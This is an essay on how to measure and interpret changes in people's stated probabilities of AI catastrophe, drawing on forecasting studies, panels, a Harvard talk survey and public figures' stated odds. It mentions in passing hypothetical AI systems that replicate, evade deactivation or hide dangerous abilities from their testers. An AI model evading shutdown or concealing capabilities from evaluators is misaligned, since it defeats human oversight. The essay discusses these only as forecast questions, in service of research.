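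The results can't replace retesting people, because the models' answers vary for a different reason. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random from the likely ones, and users can often reduce that randomness. Ruth's answers vary with her mood, her memory and whatever she is thinking about. Kauk also cautions that the models' outputs are not beliefs and probably echo published estimates, since 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

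Having language models imitate particular people doesn't make them change their answers as often as those people do. The researchers who retested 200 people after two weeks also ran language-model simulations of them twice. The simulations based on interviews gave the same answer both times to 96% of the General Social Survey questions, compared with 80% for the people themselves. Using those simulations to estimate how often people change their answers would have given 4%, when the real figure was 20%.

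## How much a well-reasoned estimate should move

Some of the change from Ruth's 4% to her 6% may not be noise. If she learned something in the three weeks between her answers, her estimate should have moved. A tester may not know enough about AI to judge how far, but the rules of probability also limit the pattern of a person's changes over time, and anyone can check that pattern.

### Today's estimate and next month's

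Suppose Ruth says 4% but expects to say 6% next month, because the news about AI keeps getting worse. If she expects news that bad, she already has a reason to say 6% today. Her probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold next month, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks she is equally likely to stay at 4% or rise to 8%, she should say 6% now.

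In April and May 2023, FRI collected figures that illustrate the rule. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were skeptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. They defined existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The skeptics' median probability that AI would cause this by 2100 was about 0.1%.

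One question concerned METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. Would METR or a similar project conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate autonomously, acquire resources and evade deactivation? The skeptics' median probability for this warning was 1%, and their median estimate of catastrophe if it came was also 1%. If x is the estimate without the warning, then

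0.1% = (1% × 1%) + (99% × x),

which makes x about 0.091%.

The expected change is zero, but a skeptic with these views has a 99% chance of becoming slightly less worried and a 1% chance of becoming ten times as worried. So a slow decline in someone's estimate isn't a mistake in itself. A person who gives extinction a 10% chance within ten years, spread evenly over the period, should be down to about 5% after five years because extinction hasn't happened yet.

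The rule applies to probabilities, not log-odds. In the skeptics' example, the expected log-odds fall by 0.07. A tester who tracks small estimates in log-odds should therefore expect a slight downward drift even from coherent people.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the estimate with the warning but calculated the one without it, so none of the skeptics said 0.091%. If asked, some might have stayed at 0.1%. That would be a small contradiction, because the weighted average of 0.1% without the warning and 1% with it is 0.109%, not 0.1%. Asking for both figures would turn the rule into another coherence check.

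### Saying in advance what would change your mind

A person who gives a conditional estimate also commits to what their estimate will be if the condition is met. Once the event happens, or the deadline passes without it, a tester can compare the person's new estimate with the one they gave in advance.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to collect such commitments. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. They then named events, usually at three successive dates, that they considered at least 10% likely and that would significantly change their answer. They could make each event's probability conditional on the earlier events, which gives the tree its branches.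 The researchers turned these ideas into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated the chance of each event and the chance of extinction if it happened.

The fourth rule limits how far a person's estimate can rise after an event. If they give extinction a probability of P(U) and the event a probability of P(c), their estimate of extinction after the event can't exceed P(U)/P(c). One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance to AI systems seriously restricting people's lives by 2030, for example by freezing their assets or stopping them from voting. If that happened, this person's estimate of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10%. The limit is 20%, so the answer is coherent, but it implies that half of the person's total extinction risk lies in scenarios where this one unlikely event happens. If it hasn't happened by 2030, the estimate should fall to 0.05%.

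Some events are much more useful for this purpose than others. McCaslin and colleagues measured each event's value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about extinction from finding out whether the event happened. For the superforecaster above, the answer would be worth 25% as much as knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction. The average for all eight was under 4%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. An event can also have a low value of information even when the person says it would change their estimate a lot. Ezra Karger of FRI said in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published that this was true of the METR question for the skeptics, because they thought the warning so unlikely.

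Individual answers to the METR question show how much the commitments vary. The names are pseudonyms, and the last column can be calculated from the other figures.

| Participant | Estimate in 2023 | Chance of the warning | Estimate with it | Estimate without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim, skeptic | 0.02% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.015% |
| Gus, skeptic | 0.5% | 3.5% | 5% | 0.34% |
| Yael, concerned | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
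| Ume, concerned | 60% | 6% | 3% | 63.6% |

Ume would become far less worried after a warning that would alarm the other three. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system clever enough to have these abilities would probably hide them from its testers, so a system that revealed them would probably be safe. Anyone who assumed that alarming news should raise everyone's estimate would wrongly call Ume irrational. Kim wrote that the warning would raise the risk roughly a hundredfold, but Kim's estimate would rise from 0.02% to 5%, a 250-fold increase.

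Most participants' conditional answers fitted their overall estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues checked 647 sets of forecasts and asked people to revise any that were incoherent. They dropped six sets that stayed incoherent and another seven that implied certainty one way or the other if the event didn't happen. These counts leave out contradictions that people fixed when asked, so they don't show how often the first answers were incoherent.

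These commitments may also be unstable. The skeptics' median estimate after the warning was 1% when they spent about an hour on the METR question, but 0.25% when they spent about ten minutes on a slightly different version.

People can also interpret the condition in two ways. If the US government passes strict AI laws, the laws might reduce the risk, but their passing might also be a sign that AI has become more dangerous. A commitment needs to include both effects, because the person will learn about both at once. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants included both in their answers.

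McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. The tester will have to allow for everything else people have learned by then, since seven years would bring other AI news besides, for example, the METR warning.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Most people have never said what would change their minds, but a tester can still examine a series of their past estimates. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that doesn't require knowing what the person learned. It uses two quantities:

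- **Movement** is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability.
- **Uncertainty** is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

A Bayesian updates exactly as the rules of probability require, so the expected movement in their estimate equals the expected fall in their uncertainty. When an estimate changes from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). A Bayesian's expected q is p, so the expected value of this difference is zero.

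Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. Before the first toss, the probability of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

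Now suppose a person's estimates of AI catastrophe run 10%, 50%, 10%, 50%. Each of the three changes contributes 0.4² = 0.16, so the movement is 0.48. The uncertainty at the start was 0.09, and it can't fall below zero, so a Bayesian's expected movement is at most 0.09. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k. A Bayesian would therefore move at least this much with probability at most 0.09/0.48, or about 0.19.

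That is weak evidence against one person. By this method, the probability wouldn't drop below 5% until the person had made twelve such jumps. A calculation fitted to the exact path gives a stricter limit. A Bayesian who starts at 10% has at most a 20% chance of reaching 50%, then at most a 56% chance of returning to 10%, and then at most a 20% chance of reaching 50% again, so the chance of the whole path is at most about 2%. But a tester who picks the calculation after seeing the path can make many histories look suspicious, and in a panel of a hundred people, one or two might follow such a path by chance.

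The test becomes much stronger when the tester adds up movement across many people or questions. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 before relying on the usual statistical approximation. Coherent people who start at 10% contribute at most 0.09 each on average, so the tester would need at least 34 of them to reach that total. The tester would need about 3,000 skeptics who start at 0.1%, so the test is nearly useless for very low estimates.

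These numbers also hold only if people change their estimates for separate reasons. AI forecasters mostly follow the same news, and the test counts any move toward 50% as excess movement. If a whole panel rises from 10% to 20% after one alarming discovery, each member's movement is 0.01 while their uncertainty increases by 0.07. The panel would appear to have overreacted even if everyone had responded perfectly. It would help to include unrelated questions, on which the same people receive different news.

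Occasion noise adds movement too. If someone's answers vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, each repetition adds 0.0018 on average, so after 50 repetitions noise alone has added the full 0.09. Augenblick and Rabin find that small errors matter little in most data. They would treat large random errors as a failure the test should detect, rather than remove them before running it.

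Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%. People whose estimates moved more than others' on one event tended to show the same pattern on other events, so excess movement seems to be a lasting personal trait. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came close to passing the test once Augenblick and Rabin had removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise. For an algorithm that predicted baseball games, movement was slightly smaller than the fall in uncertainty.

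Nobody seems to have applied the test to estimates of AI catastrophe. The results from geopolitical forecasters suggest that some excess movement would be normal, but those forecasters soon learned the outcomes, which may have affected how they updated.

### Moving too little

An estimate can also move too little, but this is harder to detect in one person because a flat series of estimates may only mean that nothing important happened. For example, the median skeptic in the 2023 study should expect their estimate to stay within 0.01 percentage points of 0.1% unless the METR warning comes.

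Commitments make underreaction easier to see. If METR publishes the warning and Gus moves from 0.5% to only 0.8%, instead of the promised 5%, Gus has underreacted by Gus's own standard, unless other news was reassuring or Gus has since found a flaw in the original reasoning.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If the same is true of AI risk, people may change their estimates too much after each minor product release and too little after something like the METR warning. These errors could partly cancel in the movement test, so a normal total wouldn't prove that someone was updating well.

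In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues studied a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament and found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Less skilled forecasters tended to stick to their first answers or make rare, large changes.

A person should still make a large update all at once rather than spread it over several months. If a report convinces Ruth that the risk is 8%, moving from 4% to 5% now and planning to reach 8% by summer breaks the rule that her expected change is zero. Frequent small changes make sense when each one responds to new information. That is often possible in geopolitics, where news about a negotiation or an election arrives every week. Some evidence about AI may come in larger pieces. METR either announces that models have all three abilities or it doesn't, and the skeptics said that the announcement would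 multiply their estimate by ten.

### Reasons for a large revision

Surprising evidence can justify a large revision, but a coherent person can't expect to be surprised often. Their estimate has at most a 25% chance of ever reaching four times its present value, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten times that value.

The conditional-trees study includes two increases of about this size. In July 2023, the superforecasters estimated the probability of extinction by AI. Seven of them answered a second survey in early 2024, in which they considered all sixteen combinations of four events. One had raised their estimate from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five hadn't changed theirs. Two in seven is close enough to a quarter that these increases are no sign of incoherence. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the two may have responded to events in the intervening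 months or to thinking through the scenarios. The format may also have contributed, because the second survey calculated each person's overall estimate from their sixteen answers and showed it to them.

A new argument can change an estimate without any new facts. The textbook Bayesian already knows everything that follows from their beliefs, but real people overlook things. Someone who planned to raise their estimate after a METR warning might hear Ume's argument and decide to lower it instead. The rule about expected change is still useful. A person who is sure that a certain book will double their estimate should ask why they haven't doubled it already. One good answer is that the book might persuade them even if it is wrong, but then they should be wary of changing their estimate after reading it.

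Finally, a person may reinterpret the question. Participants in the 2023 study estimated the risk of catastrophe if world economic output exceeded its previous record by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Vincent and Stella both belonged to the concerned group. Vincent took such growth as a sign of powerful AI and gave catastrophe a 60% chance if it happened. Stella noticed that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so growth that fast would mean people had controlled very powerful systems. Stella gave catastrophe only a 1% chance. A forecaster who first reasoned like Vincent and then noticed the exclusion could make a very large revision without learning anything new about AI.

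The METR question has a similar ambiguity. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked what evading deactivation meant. It could mean keeping spare copies that start up when one is switched off, or something much harder, such as breaking into secure private computing clusters. Someone who moved from the easier reading to the harder one would have good reason to lower their estimate of the chance of the warning and raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the warning occurred.

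When someone greatly revises their estimate, the tester should ask how they understood the question each time. If their interpretation changed, the tester can ask them to answer again using the original one, and count only the difference between that answer and their first as movement.

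## How far estimates moved in tournaments, panels and after arguments

Between June and October 2022, the XPT's 169 superforecasters and experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war and other threats, and answered dozens of shorter-range questions. Over four stages, they worked in teams to refine their forecasts and wrote up their reasons. FRI gave them a financial reason to change each other's minds by offering bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. FRI used these predictions as a substitute for accuracy, since nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet.

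Hadshar gives the median estimates of extinction by AI at the end of the tournament:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| All AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters best at predicting others (16) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| AI experts best at predicting others (5) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

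Superforecasters' and AI experts' final estimates for 2100 were 2.1 apart in log-odds. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially moved the other. But a fall in the experts' median from 4% to 3% might count as no material change, and so might several large individual changes in opposite directions.

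Dropouts make the movement harder to measure. A reader of the announcement pointed out that 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts left before the end. Suppose nine experts start, five at 1% and four at 10%, so their median is 1%. If four of the people at 1% quit, the median of the remaining five is 10%, even though nobody changed an answer. The only safe comparison is between the first and last answers of the people who finished.

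Many participants also had little real debate. One, commenting on the announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it came. This person's teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted to set up calls, and couldn't remember ever having a comment thread where both sides learned something and changed their beliefs. Peter McCluskey, who describes taking part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, was surprised to meet smart people who thought recent AI advances were mostly hype, because he had spent so much time on the forum LessWrong. He wasn't prepared to argue with them. Rosenberg and colleagues also quote Damien Laird, who saw fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on.

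Some people answered carelessly too. One participant recalled forecasters who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, and one who estimated that fewer than 100 future humans would ever live.

Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians patiently weighing weak evidence. They think it would be less puzzling if people mostly looked for evidence that supported their existing views, knowing that no outcome would embarrass them for decades. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

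The second of these findings supports their explanation better than the first. Someone who expects danger only from systems far beyond today's would also give ordinary short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones, without any bias. A Bayesian who has already heard an argument has no reason to change their estimate when they hear it again. We can't tell from the tournament whether forecasters held to their estimates because they were stubborn, because they already knew the arguments, or because the debate was thin.

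The participants also had little track record to defer to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that have resolved, on which experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups' predictions were too late for one prominent AI milestone, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts' median date was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Asking the same people for their extinction estimates again would show whether that surprise changed their estimates, and whether the superforecasters' changed more.

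### Eight weeks with the other side

FRI designed its 2023 study partly to test whether better debate would move estimates more. It chose 11 skeptics who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the XPT and given good reasons, and 11 concerned participants whom it expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Over eight weeks in April and May, the median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They argued on a forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group in which both had to summarize the other's view. The skeptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

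| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, average | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, average | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds, from 5.8 to 5.3. The skeptics' average moved slightly away from the other group because their two highest estimates fell from 3% to 2% and from 1.5% to 1%.

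Individuals changed their estimates more than the medians suggest. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised theirs, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typo. Only six of the 22 participants kept their original answer. Most of those who changed their estimates gave reasons, which makes this study unusually informative about why estimates move.

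| Participant | Start | End | Main reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, concerned | 60% | 30% | The public and leading figures were taking the risk seriously |
| 7, concerned | 22.9% | 17.5% | Humans' effect on related species looked like a less bleak precedent |
| 13, skeptic | 1.5% | 1% | Consistency with another of this person's answers |
| 15, skeptic | 0.4% | 1.1% | The transition from human to AI control could be dangerous |
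| 16, skeptic | 0.2% | 0.1% | Earlier answers had been deliberately cautious |
| 18, skeptic | 0.1% | 0.2% | The definition covered more cases than it first seemed to |
| 21, skeptic | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | A later increase seemed likely |

On a call, Participant 21 put the chance of revising the forecast within seven years at about 50%, and thought that any revision would almost certainly be upward. Participant 21 had noticed that this conflicted with the rule that today's estimate should already include any expected change. The conflict suggested the forecast was too low, so Participant 21 multiplied it by ten. Participant 21 later multiplied it by ten again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic", after much internal debate about the number of zeros. The two changes are the same size in log-odds, but the first was a response to an argument and the second looks much more like occasion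 noise.

People may be reluctant to correct a contradiction in their estimates, as Participant 16 was. Multiplying this skeptic's answers to Carlsmith's premises gave a probability about a hundredth as large as their direct estimate of 0.2%. The participant thought the two questions had the same intent, but only halved the direct estimate, leaving it roughly fifty times as high as the product. They had originally been cautious partly because they disliked forecasting 0%.

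Participant 18, a skeptic, also raised an estimate and then partly lowered it after thinking harder about the definition. At first, "a million years" of economic collapse had sounded too remote to matter. The participant raised the estimate after realizing that a disaster in this century could count even if the last people died in 2120 or 2220. A better sense of how worried some of AI's developers were also contributed to the increase. The participant later lowered the estimate after working out that an economy below $1 trillion implied the deaths of at least 85% of people. New thoughts about military AI also contributed to the decrease.

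News mattered to the concerned group. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and politicians and the public were starting to react. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates credited that reaction, so the group's fall from 25% to 20% is poor evidence that the skeptics persuaded anybody. The reasons people gave help to separate the effect of news from the effect of argument, although people don't always know why they changed their minds. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without taking part in the discussions, so we don't know how far the estimates would have moved without them.

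Selection should explain little of the slight convergence. People chosen for an extreme answer tend to give a milder one next time, because the extreme answer was partly due to chance. But FRI chose the skeptics for their 2022 forecasts and the concerned participants mostly on recommendation, and it measured movement from new forecasts made at the start of the project.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap either, since by the end each group could list the other's best arguments fairly well. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' lists left out one of the concerned group's points, that survival requires many things to go right. The skeptics themselves had argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong. The omission is significant because the choice between these framings affects which outcome a person treats as the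 default.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans in most economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected it in 2045. To agree about the risk by 2100, one side would have to revise its view of how fast the world can change, which is a lot to expect from eight weeks of discussion.

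The participants' own conditional forecasts implied that they would keep disagreeing. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would issue its warning by 2030, and by their forecasts, learning the answer would close the gap by only about 5% on average. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether other superforecasters would change their minds. One skeptic had already doubled an estimate because most people's were higher. Such changes can spread through a group without any new evidence about AI, so ten people changing their estimates together may provide much less evidence than ten independent judgments.

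### An evening at Harvard

The participants in both FRI studies were experienced forecasters or specialists. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured how a general audience responded to an hour of argument. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, who had reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

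Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after. They used the AI Impacts question about extinction or severe disempowerment, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, so the answers are conditional probabilities. People chose one of seven bands, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Of about 180 people present, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, and the researchers could match both answers for 89 of them.

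Of those 89 people, 54 (61%) chose the same band both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The average, calculated from band midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Average change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
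| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all about the subject and moved up.

Random noise is a poor explanation for this pattern. If people had wavered randomly between neighboring bands, they would have moved down about as often as up, and 29 or more of 35 changes would go up only about once in 17,000 tries. Noise can favor one direction when many people start at the end of a scale, since someone in the lowest band can only rise. But this audience's answers averaged about 50%, and people's first answers didn't significantly predict who would move.

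If the six people who moved down did so only by chance, chance probably moved about six others up. That would leave around 23 people, a quarter of the matched sample, who moved up because of something about the evening.

It is less clear why their estimates moved, because there was no control group. The arguments may have persuaded them. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just listened to for an hour, or become more worried simply by thinking about extinction for that long. The survey was anonymous, which should reduce the pressure but, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, can't remove it. Also, 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the matched sample would exaggerate the talk's effect.

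Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people who raised their probabilities tended to report larger gains. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people updated their beliefs. But pressure from a confident speaker and a sympathetic audience would probably make people feel surer too, so the rise in confidence can't show whether they were persuaded or pressured.

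The differences by familiarity are more useful. Before the event, people who knew the arguments well gave much the same estimates as people who didn't. The newcomers' estimates then changed most, as you would expect if the arguments were new to them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates. There was only about a 1% chance of that result if they had been as likely to do so as everyone else in the sample. The evidence that the talk made experts *less* worried is much weaker, since it rests on two people. This pattern doesn't rule out social pressure, because people with no settled view may be easier both to inform and to pressure.

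A control audience that heard Soares speak about something else would show how much people's answers change over an ordinary evening. Asking everyone again at home a month later would help separate social pressure from persuasion, because the effect of social pressure should fade faster than that of a good argument. The online experiment, in which people read an argument for AI risk by themselves, is a partial comparison. Increases only slightly outnumbered decreases there, a much more even split than at Harvard. The difference might come from being in the room, from having an hour of discussion instead of a short text, or from the audience having chosen to attend.

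The Harvard levels are hard to compare with other groups' estimates. AI researchers gave a median of 5% to the original question in 2023, but they weren't told to assume that nobody would interfere with the companies. The Harvard audience had also signed up for an event about a book with an alarming title. The changes are easier to interpret, but the bands are uneven. Moving from "under 5%" to "5–20%" changes the log-odds by about 1.7 between midpoints, twice as much as moving from "40–60%" to "60–80%".

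### One panel, nine months apart

To see how opinions respond to ordinary news, a researcher can ask the same people again after several months in which nobody tried to persuade them. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) LEAP panel roughly fits this design. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers to the same question from the summer of 2025 and from April and May 2026. The question was about AI's overall impact by 2040, not about catastrophe. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of a scale by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. FRI then calculated each person's expected level.

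| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, so the changes can't come from different people joining the panel. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and closed about half the gap. They most often considered "technology of the decade" the likeliest level in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026, which the experts had favored more strongly. Unlike in the XPT, one group moved toward the other, though probably more because of events than because the experts persuaded them.

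Many participants changed their forecasts by much more than the small average changes suggest. About 15% raised their forecast by more than a full level, and 11% lowered theirs by that much. If those figures describe the 264, about 40 people made large moves up and 29 made large moves down. Chance could easily produce a split that close to even, unlike the 29 to 6 split at Harvard. The large moves may be mostly noise, with a smaller shared rise on top. They could also be real changes in both directions, if some people were impressed by the new models and others were disappointed by how slowly businesses used them.

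A retest two weeks after the first round would have shown how many of the large moves to put down to noise.

### New samples after big news

Most surveys taken before and after major news ask different people each time. AI Impacts, for example, surveyed AI researchers in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and in 2023, after GPT-4. The medians didn't change on the two extinction questions asked in both years, but the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier.

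The surveys suggest that the typical stated risk didn't jump after a year of extraordinary news, but they can't show how many individual researchers raised or lowered their estimates. A median can stay at a round number like 5% even if many people on either side of it change their answers. Grace and colleagues also recruited from more publication venues in 2023, so the two samples may have differed. For both reasons, the surveys don't establish that the two releases changed researchers' views on timing but not on danger.

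The same limit applies to any poll taken before and after the warnings of September 2026, when Hubinger posted an estimate above 10%. Suppose that 30% of a sample of 1,000 people put the risk above 10% in August, and 35% of a new sample do so in October. Sampling error alone would rarely produce a rise that big. But the rise would be the same whether 5% of the public had moved above the 10% threshold and nobody had moved below it, or 25% had moved above it and 20% below. In the first case, opinions are steady and the warnings changed a few minds. If instead nearly half the public crossed the threshold in one direction or the other, a single poll is a poor guide to what a particular person will answer next month.

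Telling those cases apart requires a panel, whose members should answer before the news, after it, and ideally twice during a quiet period to measure noise. But being asked about AI every month may lead them to read more about it and so change their views. Asking a fresh sample once, alongside the panel, would show whether that had happened. LEAP already surveys its members monthly, so it would be a convenient place for a repeated question about catastrophe.

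### Earlier, later and earlier again

The fullest record of repeated forecasts by named individuals concerns the arrival of AGI, here meaning AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It covers timing and not catastrophe. Among well-known forecasters who have given at least two dated estimates with some range of uncertainty, the general direction has reversed twice:

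| Period | General direction of revisions | Examples and exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023–2024 | Earlier | Tamay Besiroglu was an exception |
| 2025 | Later | Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Dario Amodei and Peter Wildeford moved later; Benjamin Todd moved earlier |
| January–April 2026 | Earlier | Everyone who revised moved earlier, including Kokotajlo and Lifland |

If these changes were independent noise, some people would have moved each way in every period, so the shared direction suggests a shared cause. New models are the obvious candidate, but these forecasters also read each other's work. Kokotajlo and Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, so when they revise in the same direction, it would be a mistake to count them as two separate reactions to the news.

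A Bayesian's estimates may well move later and then earlier again, so such a reversal doesn't necessarily show indecision. But a Bayesian can't foresee the reversal. If Kokotajlo had expected in late 2025 to return to earlier dates by spring, he should have returned to them immediately. Nothing in the published dates suggests that he expected it.

The reversals also look smaller as probabilities. Suppose a forecaster's median date for AGI goes from 2030 to 2033 and back, and their probability of AGI by the end of 2030 goes from 50% to 35% and back. In the movement test, each change contributes 0.15², for a total of 0.045. That is far below the initial uncertainty of 0.25, which is the most a Bayesian's estimate would be expected to move before the outcome is known. Reversals of that size would have to continue for years before they became suspicious.

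The record probably exaggerates how often forecasters change their minds, because people tend to publish a new date when they have changed it and say nothing when they haven't. It also mixes forecasts of different capabilities. Some refer to an AI that outperforms the best programmers, and others to one that can do 99% of remote work. The same person has sometimes switched between definitions, so an apparent revision of a year or two may partly reflect a different definition. During 2025, the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus also moved later, but that forecast can change without any one person changing theirs, because the site's users come and go.

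When someone changes their forecast of when AGI will arrive, the new date doesn't show whether their estimate of catastrophe also changed. Someone who moves their forecast from 2033 to 2030 may become more worried, because safety researchers would have three fewer years to prepare. Another person may make the same change but keep their estimate of catastrophe by 2100, because they already expected AGI long before then and think the outcome depends on how hard the technical problem is. Researchers would have to ask for both the date and the probability each time to find out.

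## Reading a public figure's record of stated odds

Public figures such as Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk are unlikely to fill in an AI risk questionnaire twice, three weeks apart. But they have been giving odds in interviews and posts for years, and a tester can use those statements as a rough substitute for a retest. The main weakness is that the questions vary. One interviewer asks about extinction, another asks about AI taking control, and a journalist may then shorten the answer. A person's stated odds can therefore differ even if their beliefs haven't changed.

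### Keeping a log

For each statement, the tester finds the original recording or text and logs the date, the exact words, the event, the time horizon and any conditions. If the tester can find only a press quotation or a summary, the log notes this. The tester leaves blank anything the person didn't specify, so an estimate with no time horizon isn't logged as an estimate for 2100, even if that seems the natural reading.

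The tester then puts each difference between statements into one of five classes:

| Class | When it applies |
| --- | --- |
| Reporting error | The original words differ from the published version |
| Different question | The event, horizon or conditions differ, so one person could hold both views at once |
| Change of audience | The person says they chose a number with particular listeners or a particular use in mind |
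| Announced update | The person says their view has changed, ideally with a date and a reason |
| Unexplained contradiction | None of the above applies, and no coherent set of beliefs fits both statements |

The order matters because a difference between two statements is an unexplained contradiction only if the other explanations fail and the statements were made at about the same time. If someone said 20% in 2023 and 5% in 2025 without comment, the tester can record only an unexplained shift. The tester can attribute a change to a different audience only if the person gives that explanation, because guesses about motives could explain away any change.

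### Hinton's 10–20%

Hinton has answered questions about the chance of AI wiping out humanity unusually often, but at first he wouldn't give a number. When an interviewer asked him for one in 2023, he joked that it was somewhere between 0% and 100%, then called that outcome "not inconceivable", according to the transcript in the post *Geoffrey Hinton*.

| Date | Where | Answer | Event and horizon |
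| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Interview | "Not inconceivable" | AI wiping out humanity, no date |
| 2023 | Unknown | About 10% | Catastrophic consequences for humanity, no date |
| April 2024 | Question-and-answer session | Above 50% on his own reasoning, 10–20% after allowing for other people's views | "The existential threat", no date |
| 2025 | CBS | 10–20% | AI taking control, no date |
| August 2025 | Ai4 conference, Las Vegas | 10–20% | AI wiping out humanity, no date |
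| 9 September 2026 | BBC | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI killing all humans within ten years |
| October 2026 | *The Guardian* | 10–20%, but "not predicting" | Extinction in the coming decades |
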